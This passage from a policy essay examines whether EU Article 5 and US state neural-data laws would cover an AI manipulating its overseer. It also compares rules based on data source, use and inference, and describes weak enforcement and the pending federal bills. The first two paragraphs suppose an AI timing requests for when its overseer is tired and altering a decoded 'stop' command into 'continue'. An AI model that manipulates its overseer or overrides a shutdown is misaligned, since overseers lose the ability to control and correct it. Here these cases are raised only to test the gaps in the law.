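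An AI could also influence its overseer without deception, by submitting truthful requests when the overseer is tired. Article 5's separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't cover tiredness, only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. The general ban on manipulation is more useful, because the guidelines describe manipulative techniques as exploiting cognitive biases or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. Fatigue at the end of a shift seems to fit that description.

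Article 5 fits even less well if the AI alters what the overseer sends. Suppose the overseer decides to stop the AI, but the AI causes the decoder to transmit "continue". Nothing has impaired the overseer's judgement or distorted their decision. The ban could still apply if a colleague acted on the false approval, since the AI would then have deceived the colleague. If the command went straight to a machine, the AI might not have manipulated anyone.

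Other laws fill only part of this gap. Criminal laws against tampering with computers generally apply only if a person acted knowingly. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective device without proof of intent, but usually only after someone has suffered a loss. In the United States, an overseer in the third case would have no law like Article 5 to rely on. The FTC might act if a vendor had misled its customers about the AI's safety, but its case would be about the sale rather than the overseer's judgement.

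### Regulating the use or the source

All four of the earlier state laws base their rules on where data come from. Muñoz argues that lawmakers should instead regulate how people use neural data. He thinks this would protect the people whose data are used without stalling basic research, which now faces definitions that vary from state to state. A researcher who shares brain scans to study memory may hold the same kind of data as a company that mines scans to predict purchases, and a rule based on the data's source treats them alike.

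In *Beyond neural data*, Pintarelli and Oxley go further by proposing to regulate inferences about mental or health states, whatever data they come from. Heart rhythms can indicate stress, and eye movements can reveal attention and mental effort. A law limited to brain recordings would not cover either kind of data. Oxley is the chief executive of Synchron, so he has a commercial interest in rules that do not single out implants, but the examples do not depend on his position.

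The Neurorights Foundation had already argued the opposite in its April 2026 briefing. It recommends that new state laws protect only neural data, partly because it considers information from other body sensors much less sensitive. It also cites political obstacles, noting that all four states it examined had considered and rejected broader rules, and warning that each additional kind of data brings its own industry opponents. The American Medical Association also opposes extending the definition, because it considers inferences from other sensors a distinct category with its own regulatory needs.

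For overseers, Muñoz and Pintarelli and Oxley have the better argument about what to forbid, since an AI can pick moments of weakness without any brain data. But the Foundation is more convincing on what regulators can check, because an inspector can see that a headset records brain activity, while the data is used inside a company's software. Limits on collection also protect people against future decoders that nobody can yet regulate.

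California's employment law forbids employers both to collect neural data and to use AI surveillance tools to infer emotions from any source. But tiredness is not obviously an emotional state, so an employer's AI might still be allowed to infer it from slow replies, even though the employer could not use a headset to detect it from neural data.

Neither side's approach in this dispute would do much to prevent manipulation through brain stimulation. Rules about data or inferences govern what others learn from a brain, but a company can change a brain's activity without learning anything from it. Preventing that requires a ban on the influence itself, like the one Vermont dropped.

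### Little enforcement so far

In the Emotiv judgment, still the best-known ruling on consumer brain data, the court ordered the company to delete one man's recordings. No regulator or court appears to have publicly punished anyone for manipulating a person through a BCI. Interaxon, the headband maker, revised its privacy policy after questions from journalists.

This is partly because the laws are new. Connecticut's definition took effect only in July 2026, and Delaware's law is not yet in force. Most of the bills that states considered in 2026 also rely for enforcement on attorneys general, who have many other priorities, and only a few would let individuals sue. Human rights lawyer Susie Alegre told Spichak that Europe already has laws against exploiting people's data, and that the problem is enforcing them, because "it's very hard to take a tech company to court".

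Attorneys general can win large cases when they choose to. In August 2026, Delaware announced its share of a $12.1 billion settlement between many states and Meta over the sharing of Facebook users' information. But that case concerned ordinary personal data from an enormous number of people, while BCI makers have few customers and, so far, little money to pay. EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind* (2026), a consumer guide, says that many neurotechnology products do not fully follow existing ethical standards, partly because clear rules and legal accountability are still missing. It advises people to choose products carefully in the meantime, but this is little help to employees whose company chooses the device.

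Congress has not acted on the issue. The MIND Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would direct the FTC to study how the law should protect neural data, but would not itself ban manipulation. The bill was awaiting action in April 2026, according to The Machine Herald's *Neural Data Privacy Bills Sweep Across US States* (2026), an article written by an AI model, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it since. Another federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, could weaken existing protections. The privacy group EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) warns that it would stop states from passing stronger privacy laws as technology changes.
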